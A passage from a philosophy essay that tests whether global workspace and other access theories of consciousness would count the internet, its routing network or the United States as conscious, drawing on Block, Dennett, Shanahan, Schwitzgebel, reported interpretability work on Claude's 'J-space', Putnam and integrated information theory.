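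However, each router runs this competition separately. The routers have no common space that the winning route enters, and different routers usually choose different routes. APNIC emphasises that there is "no single authoritative view" of the routing table, because every view is relative to the router that holds it. A broadcast in the brain also lets processes with different jobs, such as memory and speech, work on the same content, whereas a route withdrawal goes to tens of thousands of networks whose routers all do roughly the same job with it.

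Routing messages carry very little content. On 7 July 2025 a fire at the Ramses telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people, and APNIC recorded a disturbance in the routes of four Egyptian networks. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 blocks of addresses while cleaning up its announcements. A router that received withdrawals on both days would have treated them in the same way. People who heard about the fire could infer that the stock exchange might suspend trading, which it did, or that road traffic would be bad. A router cannot draw such conclusions and can only send packets another way or stop sending them.

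Most of the route updates that Huston counted at one router on 8 May 2025 made no difference to where it sent traffic. He chose that day because nothing special happened. The router received 722,489 updates about IPv4 routes, including 17,799 withdrawals, and about 80% of the address blocks had no updates all day. Dennett's standard requires actual influence, so the updates that made no difference were not candidates for consciousness.

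Rerouting probably doesn't count as the control of action on Block's definition, because he requires rational control and the router follows a fixed procedure for a single task. Chalmers's formula, "directly available for global control", is less strict, and a withdrawal that changes routes across the world might come close to meeting it. But Block resisted that formula because it might apply even to a slug, and if it also applies to a routing protocol, theorists have another reason to agree with him.

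### A video with hundreds of millions of viewers

Suppose someone uploads a video claiming that a bank is about to fail. The platform shows it to a few users and, because they keep watching, shows it to more. Viewers share it, translate it, mock it and post replies. Within days, three hundred million people have seen it.

In this example the system is the internet with its users, and it meets several conditions fairly well. It has many parallel processes, both people and programs. The video has competed with a huge number of others for attention. Its recipients help to keep it circulating by passing it on, much as Baars thought that modules keep a content in the workspace by positive feedback. The content is also available for reasoning, action and speech. Viewers infer that their savings are at risk, move their money, and warn their friends.

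But each viewer does these things with their own access to the video. If three hundred million people watch it, there are three hundred million cases of access, and we still have to find another that belongs to the system as a whole. Chalmers raises a related objection to the idea that the United States is conscious, namely that its members do the cognitive work.

A defender could answer that modules do all the processing in a brain too, and nobody takes this to show that the brain as a whole lacks access. That's a fair reply, but in a person, the broadcast makes possible something that no module could do alone, such as hearing a warning, remembering an appointment and deciding to leave early. The defender would need to find some comparable reasoning or action that draws on the video and that we can't assign to the viewers one at a time.

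A run on the bank does not meet Block's definition, which requires the content to control the action rationally. Each depositor acts on the video to protect their own savings, and the collapse results from these separate decisions. No depositor can bring down a bank alone, and perhaps none of them wants to. Nothing has used the premise that the bank is failing as a reason to make it fail. The case would be different if the internet had aims that the collapse served, but whether it has such aims is a question about group agents.

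The bottleneck is also in the wrong place, because it limits each viewer rather than the platform. A viewer can watch only one video at a time, so videos compete fiercely for each person's attention, but the platform can show different videos to different people at the same moment. The claim that a bank is failing and the claim that it is sound can both spread to huge audiences through different videos, and nothing requires the system to choose between them.

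A list of trending topics comes closer to what the theory describes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed giving the Smallville agents a workspace, with a function that periodically selects fifty items: the ten most salient perceptions, and the forty beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. A platform that lists its fifty most popular topics selects items in a similar way and shows the same result to many users. But the proposed workspace also forms plans from the selected items and checks that they are coherent, whereas a trending list only displays its topics, and any thinking about them is done by the people who read it.

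The results for the three examples are as follows.

| Condition | Stored page (the web) | Route withdrawal (the bare network) | Viral video (the internet with its users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Yes | Many routers, but with nearly the same job | Yes, both people and programs |
| Competition for a workspace | No, since storage excludes nothing | Only inside each router | Strong, but for places in many separate feeds and heads |
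| Processing that adds coherence | No | Only in the choice of paths | By individuals and groups; rival versions survive |
| Broadcast | No, the server sends it on request | Wide, but to routers only | Wide, but different users receive different things |
| Use in reasoning | By readers | No | By each viewer |
| Control of action | By readers | Forwarding of packets only | By each viewer |
| Use in speech | By readers | No | By each viewer |

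On these results, Satisfaction is false for the bare network, and the example of the stored page doesn't support it for the web. It is less clear whether Satisfaction is true for the internet with its users, because that system's parts include people who can do everything on the list. But there is no evidence that the system as a whole does any of it.

Critics of access theories could still appeal to weaker criteria. On Schwitzgebel's looser definition of the workspace, the video may qualify if processes in different people's heads count as part of one system. Dennett's version also does without a central workspace, and the video is literally famous. But his version requires the famous content to gain control of what some body or agent does, and it requires parts much less intelligent than the whole. The internet with its users has very intelligent parts, and it's hard to identify anything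 the whole is doing.

### Limited capacity and sustained broadcast

Theorists may want further conditions, and there are reasons for adding them that don't depend on the internet, though a critic will suspect theorists of adding them just to keep it out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection about small models, on which a network of about five neurons could come close to meeting their conditions: two to sense things, one for ignition, one for processing and one to move a robotic limb. It is implausible that such a network has experiences. They are sympathetic to the objection, and ask whether any extra condition is intuitively plausible and well motivated by the scientific study of consciousness, and whether artificial systems are likely to meet it. Asking whether a condition is well motivated is also a reasonable test for special pleading.

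There is good reason to require limited capacity. Experiments such as those on the attentional blink are evidence of a bottleneck in people. Butlin and colleagues add an engineering rationale, which is that a small shared space saves modules from having to communicate in pairs and forces the system to form compact representations that combine several senses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiment about ten thousand items may show that the exact size of the space doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that a system could do without selection, and they keep a bottleneck in their own list of criteria.

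It is equally reasonable to require sustained broadcast. On Baars's account, a content has to stay in the workspace, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how to build this into an artificial agent, using a function that periodically compares the current contents with new ones and discards the weakest. This requirement would make little difference to the viral video, which keeps its audience for days because people keep sharing it. It counts more clearly against BGP, which has no periodic refresh. APNIC notes that an overloaded router may drop updates and keep advertising "ghost" routes to addresses that can no longer be reached.

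These two conditions are legitimate, but they don't settle the hardest case. A version of the internet with one worldwide front page, a fixed number of places on it and a rule for replacing old stories would meet both.

### Does a workspace need a body?

Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, sets a requirement that would exclude even that version. Shanahan provisionally accepts workspace theory but thinks a workspace can make a conscious subject only if it controls a body that occupies one connected region of space.

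Shanahan starts from the premise that all the modules in a workspace must be able to interpret what it broadcasts, and that they must serve a common purpose, since otherwise nothing would determine which content should be broadcast. In an animal, the body meets both needs. When a person sees a cat, every process in their brain can treat the signal as being about this cat, here, now, without a description to identify it. All the processes also serve to keep the same body alive and well. Shanahan thinks that this shared reference to one body and its surroundings gives the contents of the workspace a point of view.

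He compares this with a village radio station. Residents phone in with news of fetes, jumble sales and car accidents, and the station chooses what to broadcast. Shanahan grants that the residents and the station together "in a sense" form a global workspace. But a caller who has seen an accident can't say "over there" and expect listeners elsewhere to understand. She has to say something like "the bypass east of Aylsham". The internet has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its cameras and sensors are all over the world, so a message needs a name, an address or a description for a distant recipient to know what it's about.

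The common purpose is even harder to find. APNIC describes the management of routing as a tragedy of the commons, in which one network's attempt to save money on its traffic adds to the load on every other network. The system relies heavily on the operators' "enlightened self-interest", whereas an animal's organs ordinarily work together without any appeal to self-interest.

Shanahan required a body because he wanted to answer philosophers who think that no objective theory can explain a subjective point of view, and he proposed that the body supplies one. His motive had nothing to do with networks, which suggests that the requirement isn't special pleading, but he knew what it implied for scattered systems. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had allowed for "distributed beings" with widely scattered sense organs, and Shanahan says in a footnote that such beings can't be conscious subjects.

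The argument for this stronger claim is incomplete. Shanahan shows that a body is a very good way to give modules a shared frame of reference and a common purpose, but not that it is the only way. Proper names give the village a shared frame of reference, and a well-run organisation might supply the purpose. Schwitzgebel would presumably see the insistence on one connected lump of matter as an example of the prejudice he calls contiguism. The two functional requirements, intelligible messages and a common purpose, seem much better supported than the spatial one, and the internet has trouble meeting the common-purpose requirement even if a body isn't required.

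Requiring a body for consciousness departs somewhat from workspace theory as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini understand it. Chandaria and colleagues, who now include Shanahan, classify theories of consciousness by the level of description each takes to be critical. They distinguish the computational level from the levels of the organism and of the organism in its environment. A system could have the right computational organisation but lack the features that matter at the other two levels. Requiring a body is therefore a substantive claim about where consciousness comes from, and it needs its own defence.

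### What workspace theorists require of a machine

The charge of special pleading would be justified if theorists relaxed their conditions for some artificial systems and tightened them for others. A recent case offers a check on whether they do. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, reported that the model contains something like a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the main developers of global workspace theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and had no reason to be thinking about the internet.

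Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside the model that make it more likely to produce particular words. They averaged this influence over many contexts to separate what the model is poised to report from what happens to affect its output on one occasion. They called these patterns the "J-space". The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer, but the model also uses it for reasoning.

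One experiment shows what it means for information to be available for many purposes. While Claude was reading a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" in the J-space with one of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour", and for the country's currency before the euro, "Franc". This one change affected several unrelated tasks that required flexible thought, but it didn't affect the routine task of continuing the passage, which Claude still did in Spanish.

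The internet has no single representation whose replacement would change what the whole system does. In the case of a route withdrawal, changing the entry in a router's table would alter only where packets for that address go. Routing information is more like the count of characters per line that language models keep to predict line breaks. Dehaene and Naccache point out that this count stays outside the J-space unless a task specifically calls for it. Replacing the video file on the platform would change what future viewers see, but people who had already watched it would still believe what they had learned.

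Dehaene and Naccache require two properties of a conscious machine. Global availability is the capacity to select information for deeper and more flexible processing. Self-monitoring is the capacity to gather information about oneself and include it in one's reasoning. They think the J-space has global availability, and they see preliminary signs of self-monitoring, for example when the model's hidden activity represents that someone is testing its ethics.

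They were stricter about ignition. In their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown that contents enter the J-space in an all-or-none way, and they proposed gradually increasing an image's contrast to see whether its representation switches on suddenly. Later analyses found that the model's early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation. Capacity was also in question, because the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Further work suggested that these concepts make up only about six coherent ideas.

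A researcher could try the same tests on the internet by releasing many videos of gradually increasing appeal and seeing whether they divide sharply into hits and flops. A sharp division wouldn't be enough, because ignition in the brain also shuts out competing contents. The researcher would also need to show that one hit makes it harder for an unrelated video to spread across the whole network, and not just because each viewer has limited time.

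Dehaene and Naccache worried less about other differences between Claude and a brain. They expect specialised neurons with long fibres to carry the broadcast in the brain, whereas in Claude the J-space shares its units with unconscious processing. They call such implementation details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. By the same reasoning, the internet's cables and routers don't count against it.

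They describe the near absence of self-sustaining activity as a key difference, since a model like Claude processes information only in response to input. They think that producing one word after another may partly make up for this. They also mention that Claude has no body and no lasting memories of its conversations. For these reasons, they doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self and advise caution about comparing it with a human mind. But they don't make having a body a third required property, so they are more permissive than Shanahan on this point.

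The internet would do better than Claude on some of these points. It is never idle, as shown by the steady stream of routing updates that Huston describes, and it keeps extensive records of its past. It does much worse on availability, for the reasons shown in the three examples.

The evidence on self-monitoring is mixed. Beigi and Heylighen think a kind of self-awareness is emerging online, and cite the public discussion of how to redesign social media to reduce fake news and polarisation. APNIC draws on two large projects that collect routing tables from hundreds of points around the Internet, one of which has archived them every two hours for more than twenty years. Engineers and researchers use this information to reason about the network's state, but the routers' own decisions depend on what their neighbours announce, not on the archive.

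Theorists should be careful not to put too much weight on this condition. Schwitzgebel warns that defining the workspace by what a system can introspect turns workspace theory into a higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious because the system represents itself as being in it. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge the connection with such theories. Someone who excluded the internet only because it does not monitor itself would be relying on a different account of consciousness from the one the reductio is meant to refute. The absence of a shared workspace is a safer reason to exclude it, because the workspace was central to the theory from the beginning.

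## The United States as a stronger case

Unlike the internet, the United States has a government that gathers information, makes decisions and announces them, and other countries treat what it does as the act of a single party. If access-based theories imply that any large system is conscious, the United States is a likelier candidate than the internet. Schwitzgebel argues in his 2015 *Philosophical Studies* paper, mentioned earlier, that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He means that the country has a stream of experience of its own, in addition to the experiences of the people in it.

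Schwitzgebel starts from materialism in general rather than from workspace theory. He presents a series of cases and tries to show that a materialist who accepts that the early ones are conscious has no good reason to deny that the United States is conscious too.

### Rabbits, supersquids and antheads

Most materialists think rabbits have conscious experience, because a rabbit's brain and body are much like ours. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should also attribute conscious experience to aliens who behave much as we do but have a very different physiology. He invents two such species.

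The Sirian supersquid is as intelligent as a human being and writes about its emotions and dreams. Its brain is spread over nodes in a thousand tentacles, and its nerves carry light. It can detach its limbs and send them across the sea, where they keep exchanging signals with one another and the head. The squid thinks with all its limbs at once, rather than having them work alone and report back later. Its signals have a signature wavelength that keeps its thoughts separate from its neighbours'.

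Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths. They think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they make good conversation, and some who settle on Earth win political office. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own sense organs and nervous system. Antareans are very fond of Shakespeare, but no individual insect has any notion of him. The anthead is an example of a mind made up of other animals, which adds to the supersquid example of a mind whose parts are far apart.

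Schwitzgebel then imagines the squidbit, which has a supersquid's detachable limbs but is only as intelligent as a rabbit. He argues that anyone who thinks rabbits have experience should think squidbits do too. He imagines squidbits evolving until the head does little except produce new limbs, which shelter together inside a living hive that looks rather like a mammoth. No individual clearly turns into a group at any point in this history. A materialist who accepts each of these steps has accepted that scattered, rather stupid group entities can have experience, and Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is such an entity.

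The last step, from the imaginary creatures to the United States, is less secure than the others. Schwitzgebel's 2024 book *The Weirdness of the World* gives two possible reasons for accepting squidbits as conscious, depending on why rabbits qualify. Squidbits are as clever as rabbits, and they physically resemble supersquids in the way rabbits resemble us. But there is no brilliant, talkative nation, already accepted as conscious, for the United States to resemble, so it has to qualify by what it does. A materialist who accepts rabbits mainly because of their brains can therefore accept all the imaginary creatures as conscious without accepting the United States.

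Schwitzgebel considers three more general ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to deny that anybody is conscious, which he finds at least as bizarre as a conscious country. Another is to require language, but that would exclude dogs and human infants, and might not exclude a country that issues statements. The third is to require neurons connected in the right way. The United States contains about 3 × 10^19 neurons, but they sit in separate skulls. Schwitzgebel replies that anyone who requires neurons has to say which of their features matters, or they will exclude intelligent aliens for no reason. That is a fair demand, but a defender of the biological view could treat it as an open research question and suspend judgment about the country.

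### Contiguism and the Entity premise

Contiguism, the prejudice against visibly scattered things, bears on Entity, the premise that the internet is a single thing. A scattered thing can still be a single entity. A supersquid is scattered when its detached limbs are out hunting, but it would be odd to call it a mere collection. Schwitzgebel gives the example of your left shoe, the Eiffel Tower and the rings of Saturn, which nobody would ordinarily count as one entity. They fail to qualify because nothing connects what happens in one to what happens in the others, not because they are far apart.

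So the internet's spread over several continents doesn't count against it. Its fibre-optic cables even work something like the supersquid's nerves. But this only removes an objection to Entity. Schwitzgebel accepts scattered beings as entities "if they are well enough integrated in other ways". He designed the supersquid to be well integrated, but someone has to show that a real network or country is.

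He offers some evidence that the United States resembles an organism. Farmers feed people who don't farm, soldiers defend people who don't fight, and truck drivers, doctors and teachers help maintain the country, much as organs maintain a body. He even suggests that nations reproduce by fission, as Great Britain did when the United States split off. In any case, he doubts that a conscious thing has to be an organism. He leaves open whether roads and computers belong to the country's body or to its surroundings. That choice would matter more for the internet, because excluding the computers at the ends of the cables would leave only the network.

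### How much information flows between people

Brains process a great deal of information, so Schwitzgebel compares the connections inside one brain with those among Americans. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with an average of about 10^3 connections each:

10^11 × 10^3 = 10^14 connections.

The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and a human eye has about 10^8 photoreceptors. People spend most of their time looking at surroundings that people have made, so he counts 1/300 of this stimulation as information passing from person to person:

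3 × 10^8 × 10^8 × 1/300 = 10^14.

The arithmetic is correct. It is also correct in a second calculation, where a million people, or 1/300 of the population, each watch internet video at a million bits per second. That gives 10^12 bits per second from one minor activity.

However, the match between the brain and the country depends on the fraction 1/300, which Schwitzgebel assumed rather than measured. He writes "even 1/300", so he probably considers it modest. But he includes surroundings that people made themselves, so a woman looking at a shelf she put up last year might count as receiving a message. The totals also count different things, since a neural connection joins two neurons but a photoreceptor doesn't join two people. Many photoreceptors may also respond to the same patch of blank wall.

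The total also matters little to workspace theory, which requires selection and broadcast. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, and says that even an enormous computer download presumably wouldn't be conscious. He also points out that mice have fewer than 10^8 neurons, so if they are conscious, the country may not need to match a human brain. The estimate does answer the objection that people exchange far too little information for a group to be conscious. It doesn't make the United States a stronger case than the internet, though, because the video in his second calculation is internet traffic.

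### What the country does with the information

The United States is a stronger case than the internet because of how it is organised. Schwitzgebel lists several things the country does with its information, and the internet does only some of them.

| Function | Schwitzgebel's examples from the United States | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Expanding west, invading Iraq, watching space for asteroids | Lacking; operators and users have goals, but nobody has identified one for the whole |
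| Maintaining itself | Growing and distributing food, medicine, defence | Partial; routers send traffic around a fault |
| Monitoring itself | The census; the Pentagon's checks on the Army and on its own actions | Partial; engineers study records of the network, but routers don't use them |
| Reporting its own states | State Department positions, resolutions of Congress | Lacking; nobody speaks for the whole |
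| Dealing with its peers | War and reconciliation with Germany; joint monitoring of Iran with other countries | Lacking; there is no second internet for it to deal with |

He adds that the country, like a person, can report some of its internal states but not others. It can say roughly what its unemployment rate is, but not how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA.

Two of his examples help show how far the country meets the access criteria: the CIA found out where Osama bin Laden was living, and the United States killed him. Officials reasoned from the information, used it to plan a raid, and announced the result. If we can credit the country with what its officials did, the content met all three of Block's conditions, including rational control of action, which a bank run lacks. But the information wasn't broadcast, because the plan depended on very few people knowing it. On workspace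 theory, a secret that guides a state's actions resembles unconscious processing, even when the planning is clever.

The unemployment rate is closer to a broadcast. An office calculates and publishes it, and legislators, central bankers and employers all use the same figure for different purposes. But there doesn't seem to be a single small space that the figure had to compete to enter and whose contents the whole government shares. So the United States fits Block's definition better than the internet does, but it isn't clear that it has a workspace.

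Schwitzgebel doesn't test the United States against any theory in this much detail because, he explains, few theorists discuss groups, many limit themselves to humans or vertebrates, and few spell out their theories in full. He tried four theories that seemed detailed enough, including Dennett's and Fred Dretske's, and thought each most naturally implied that the United States is conscious, though all four theorists disagreed.

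### Speed, borrowed meaning and misleading comparisons

One objection comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote in 2009 about a different question, whether a conscious mind can extend beyond the head into things like notebooks. Clark thought it could not because, in his view, consciousness depends on fast, synchronised activity among neurons that nothing outside the head can currently match. People in different cities certainly interact too slowly to match it.

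Schwitzgebel replies that Clark may be right about animals on Earth, but that speed needn't be necessary everywhere. Signals might take hours to cross the brains of planet-sized aliens. Other aliens might do one thing after another very quickly instead of many things in parallel. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny either kind experience if they behaved like us. In his 2024 book, Schwitzgebel adds that a fast serial system can be hard to tell from a slower parallel one, and that engineers often run models of parallel processes on serial machines.

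The reply is convincing about speed but less so about synchrony, because the parts of a slow mind could still be synchronized at a slower pace. Schwitzgebel gave supersquids nerves that signal with light to ensure "tight temporal synchrony", so they can't be evidence that a mind can do without it. Nobody has shown that the agencies and citizens of the United States have anything like this synchrony at any timescale. Even a materialist who doesn't consider synchrony strictly necessary can count its absence as a reason to doubt that the United States is conscious.

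Dretske's objection concerns where the country's representations get their meaning. Dretske, known for explaining consciousness in terms of representation, held that a conscious system needs "natural" representations. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because its makers and users gave it that job, and that doesn't make it conscious. According to Schwitzgebel, Dretske at first excluded only representations that depend on a thing's designers, builders and users. In their correspondence, he widened the exclusion to representations that depend on the conscious states of others, which would rule out those of the United States.

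Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, not outsiders who put a label on it. He also thinks the wider rule has the strange consequence that you would lose consciousness if you inhaled tiny people who then helped to run your brain, even if your behaviour didn't change.

The difference between insiders and outsiders matters, and it also separates some of the systems that people call the internet. The web as defined here doesn't include its users, so a stored page about a closed bridge gets its meaning from people outside the system. Dretske's original rule therefore excludes the web quite easily, but not the United States or the internet with its users. The antheads are weaker support than Schwitzgebel suggests. Their opinions about Shakespeare can't come from the insects, which have none, whereas particular officials understand and can explain the American position on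 Iran's nuclear programme. He requires that a representation belong to the whole and not just to a part, and it is disputed whether the American position does.

Dennett's objection is milder. He told Schwitzgebel that the United States behaves in fewer ways than a person and is organised radically differently, so calling it conscious is unhelpful. He thought it would be misleading more than plainly false, since people would assume that the country is more like them than it is. Schwitzgebel replies that the country does more things than any individual, though he doubts that this is true of humanity as a whole, which is perhaps a closer comparison for the internet with its users. He also thinks we can avoid the misleading inferences if we are careful. For example, the United States can denounce an offender and enforce an embargo, but it can't feel blood rush to its head, and a defender of its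 consciousness need not claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like.

Careful wording would satisfy Dennett only if there were a further fact about whether the country is conscious, beyond how we describe it. Dennett equates experience with influence, which comes in degrees, so asking whether the country is conscious may not be very different from asking how closely it resembles a person. Schwitzgebel, in his 2026 book, separates the two questions. He allows that it may be convenient to say that a robot "thinks" the pills are in a certain drawer, but holds that whether the robot has experiences is a fact that doesn't depend on how we talk. If Schwitzgebel is right, Dennett's point is good advice about language but doesn't refute the argument.

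### Do the members do the work?

Chalmers's objection deserves more attention, because it concerns the structure that workspace theories describe. On this view, the United States can do complicated things, such as fight wars, but mainly because of the people in it and only to a small extent because of the relations among them. Chalmers suggested the objection in a series of emails without endorsing it, and Schwitzgebel first discussed it publicly in a blog post, *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014).

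He illustrates the objection with a two-seater homunculus, a creature that looks like an anthead but contains two small people instead of ten million insects. The two people talk constantly and control the body together, and the creature acts intelligently because each of them is intelligent. It plausibly contains two streams of experience, one for each person, and no third stream for the creature itself.

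Schwitzgebel thinks the objection relies on the principle that the abilities that make a system conscious must come largely from the relations among its parts, not from the abilities of the parts. To exclude the United States, he says, a critic would have to defend two bold claims. One is that none of the country's relevant abilities comes largely from relations among people. The other is that no conscious system could get its relevant abilities largely from the abilities of its parts.

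The claim about the country does look risky. No single American could have put astronauts on the Moon. Doing so depended on dividing the work among many people and combining the results. It is less obvious that this sort of ability makes a system conscious.

Schwitzgebel counters the claim about all conscious systems with the example of a rabbit that spots a snake. The rabbit's visual subsystems may do most of the processing and then pass the result to the rest of the animal. In workspace theories, this is the normal case. He suggests that if people are the modules, the United States might not be so different from a human mind at this very abstract level.

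However, where most of the processing happens is a separate question from what makes its result conscious. On workspace theory, the rabbit becomes conscious of the snake only through the broadcast, which is a relation among the parts. So a workspace theorist can agree that subsystems do nearly all the processing and still accept Chalmers's principle, provided it applies only to the abilities that make a system conscious. Schwitzgebel's appeal to workspace theory doesn't refute this narrower principle, so we still have to ask what communication adds in each case.

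If the parts stopped communicating, the rabbit's visual subsystems might still register the snake, but they couldn't make the rabbit run. The two people in the homunculus could each still reason, remember and talk, and so could Americans cut off from one another, although they couldn't fight a war or take a census. Communication lets Americans act on a large scale, but each of them already has the capacity for reasoning and speech that Block's definition requires. In this respect the United States resembles the two-person homunculus more than the rabbit does.

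Schwitzgebel's estimate points the same way. If each of 3 × 10^8 Americans has a brain with 10^14 connections, their brains contain 3 × 10^22 connections in total, which is 300 million times the 10^14 he counts between people. A brain divided in the same proportion would have only about 330,000 connections between its modules, or one for every 300,000 neurons. These figures are only as reliable as his estimate, and an ability need not be proportional to the number of connections. But they give some substance to Chalmers's phrase "only to a small extent".

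They also weaken Schwitzgebel's contrast between the country and the two-seater. He says that the two small people exchange little information, whereas 300 million people exchange a massive amount. But by his method of counting, each American receives about 330,000 photoreceptors' worth of information from other people, and so would each of the two small people if they had human eyes. The country's total is larger because it has more people, and the processing inside their heads grows in the same proportion. Large numbers may still matter, since 300 million people can organise themselves in ways that two can't. In that case the organisation makes the difference, and a defender has to show that it is the right kind.

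Michael, a reader of the blog post, asked for an example of something the country knows that isn't just the sum of what its members know. If the United States acts as if it is aware of bin Laden's hiding place, the obvious explanation is that some of its officials are aware of it. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel replies that explaining a group's state in terms of its members doesn't make the state unreal. In his 2024 book, he grants that everything the country does may be nothing but activity among its people, but notes that a materialist says the same about you and your cells. This is a good answer to someone who thinks reduction eliminates minds, but it doesn't answer Michael's question, because some officials know what the country is supposed to know, whereas none of your cells knows what you know.

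Another reader, John Gregg, noted that a functionalist can treat the gap between people only as a matter of degree. There is more integration within each brain than between brains, but no one can say at what point the bottleneck becomes too narrow for consciousness. Chalmers's objection therefore doesn't prove that the United States lacks experience. It does explain why workspace theory doesn't yield the conclusion that Schwitzgebel expects from materialist theories in general. The objection applies more strongly to the internet and its users taken together, because the users share information without the offices and procedures that let a country act on it.

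### What Schwitzgebel concludes

The paper's title is bolder than its ending. Schwitzgebel (2012) left four responses open when he announced the first draft in *New Paper in Draft*. A reader could accept that the United States is conscious, reject materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without accepting the conclusion, or become sceptical of this style of metaphysics. In the published version, he is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing the conclusion, a challenge to materialists, or a warning against universal theories of mind, and answers, "Perhaps to some extent all three."

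Schwitzgebel later made clear that his argument did not depend on the choice of country. The philosopher François Kammerer had replied to him in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) by restricting which parts a conscious system can have. In his 2016 response, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel says his main point is that some actual or easily arranged groups are probably conscious if materialism is true. That version of the argument could fail for the United States and still succeed for some smaller or better organised group.

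The 2024 book keeps the argument and moves the objections to an appendix. Schwitzgebel again lists four responses, but the last is now to stop theorising and take it for granted that rabbits are conscious and the United States isn't. He calls this "horrible" and prefers an "indecisive superposition" of the other three. He also says he doesn't know whether Google would be conscious if the country were, as he had said of Exxon-Mobil in the paper.

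In his 2026 book on AI, Schwitzgebel is more sceptical about the theories themselves. He still finds it natural to suppose that friendly aliens with unfamiliar insides would feel pain. But he argues that even if workspace theory were true of every vertebrate, extending it to very different systems would be a huge leap, because vertebrates may meet some further condition, perhaps a biological one, that those systems don't. He is writing about computers, but a country is at least as unlike a vertebrate as a computer is. Anyone who accepts his argument has less reason to infer experience from the functions in the table above, and also less reason to rule it out on the grounds that the United States has no workspace.

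## Whether a conscious system can have conscious parts

The internet with its users contains billions of conscious people. If a conscious system can't have conscious parts, then this combined system isn't conscious, however widely it makes information available. That rule wouldn't exclude the bare network or the web, because cables, routers and stored pages have no experiences, but it would exclude the web if some of its programs were conscious. One reader made a similar point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), suggesting that the internet might be conscious "without that consciousness being composed of any organic matter".

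Philosophers call such a rule an anti-nesting principle. Some versions forbid nesting outright, and others forbid it only in certain circumstances. The principle doesn't by itself show which level is conscious. If the United States and its citizens can't both be conscious, it might be the citizens who aren't. Another reader of the post raised this problem, and Schwitzgebel replied that defenders of the principle can fairly assume we know that individual people are conscious.

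### Putnam's bees

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that being able to feel pain is having a certain kind of functional organisation, which a machine table describes. He added the condition that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that separately have this kind of organisation. The only purpose he gave for this condition was to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers".

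The condition excludes a swarm only if the bees themselves have the organisation that pain requires, and they may be too simple for that. Internet users certainly can feel pain, so the condition seems to exclude the internet more clearly than it excludes a swarm.

Putnam's added condition fits badly with the rest of his hypothesis. Suppose a swarm and a dog have the same machine table. Putnam identifies the dog's pain with a state the table describes, and the swarm can be in that state too, but the added condition implies that the swarm feels nothing. Pain then depends partly on what the parts are like, not just on how the whole is organised.

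Block pointed out that the condition is also ambiguous. It might exclude only systems whose parts are all sentient. It would then not exclude the nation of China, whose artificial body and sense organs aren't sentient, or the internet with its users, because the cables and routers aren't sentient either. If it instead excludes any system with even one sentient part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain. Block therefore suggested excluding only systems whose sentient parts play a "crucial role" in giving the whole its organisation. A parasite doesn't play such a role, but the internet's users probably do.

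Block then gave a counterexample to his own repair. It involves people much smaller than our elementary particles, who live in a distant part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so as to imitate those particles, until they have made large amounts of imitation oxygen and carbon. You settle there without knowing this, breathe the imitation elements and grow food in them. Within a few years, your body consists mainly of crewed spaceships. Block believes you could still think and feel pain as well as before, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses haven't changed.

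Later writers usually tell a simpler story, in which tiny conscious beings enter your brain and each takes over the work of a neuron. Block's original is harder to reject, because no technique of psychology or neurophysiology would reveal any difference in his colonist, whereas a neuroscientist who examined the brain in the simpler story might find people in place of neurons.

Block, a leading sceptic about group experience, still doubted that the nation of China has experiences, but not because its parts are conscious. The colonist also depends on conscious beings and doesn't seem mindless, so their presence can't explain why the nation does. He suggested that the difference lies in how the parts' mental lives contribute to the working of the whole. He also thought that our intuitions partly reflect the reasonable view that our mental states depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology.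 The colonist keeps both, and the nation need not have either.

### The exclusion postulate

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi gives more of a reason for his principle, which is part of his integrated information theory. On this theory, consciousness depends on integrated information (Φ), a measure of how much a system's behaviour depends on connections that would be cut however the system was divided in two. The exclusion postulate adds that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. It also applies to scales of size and time, so the same neurons can't support one experience that unfolds in milliseconds and another that unfolds over hours.

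Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the postulate to two people talking. Each brain contains a set of neurons with high Φ. Conversation links the two brains, so the pair has some Φ, but much less than either brain has alone. There are therefore two experiences, and no third one for the pair. Tononi and Koch likewise conclude that the 300 million or more citizens of the United States have no collective experience. In their schematic example, five small systems each have a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system they form has only 0.03, so the five are conscious and the larger one isn't.

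Tononi and Koch defend the postulate partly by describing what experience is like. Someone lying in bed looking at their legs has only that experience, not a second one that lacks colour or a third that includes an alarm bell they can't hear. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument using the example of a person who wakes in a white room. The experience includes the scene in front of them, not just its left half, and not the wall behind their head. Tononi and Koch also argue that if one mechanism contributed to two overlapping experiences, we would be counting the causal difference it makes more than once.

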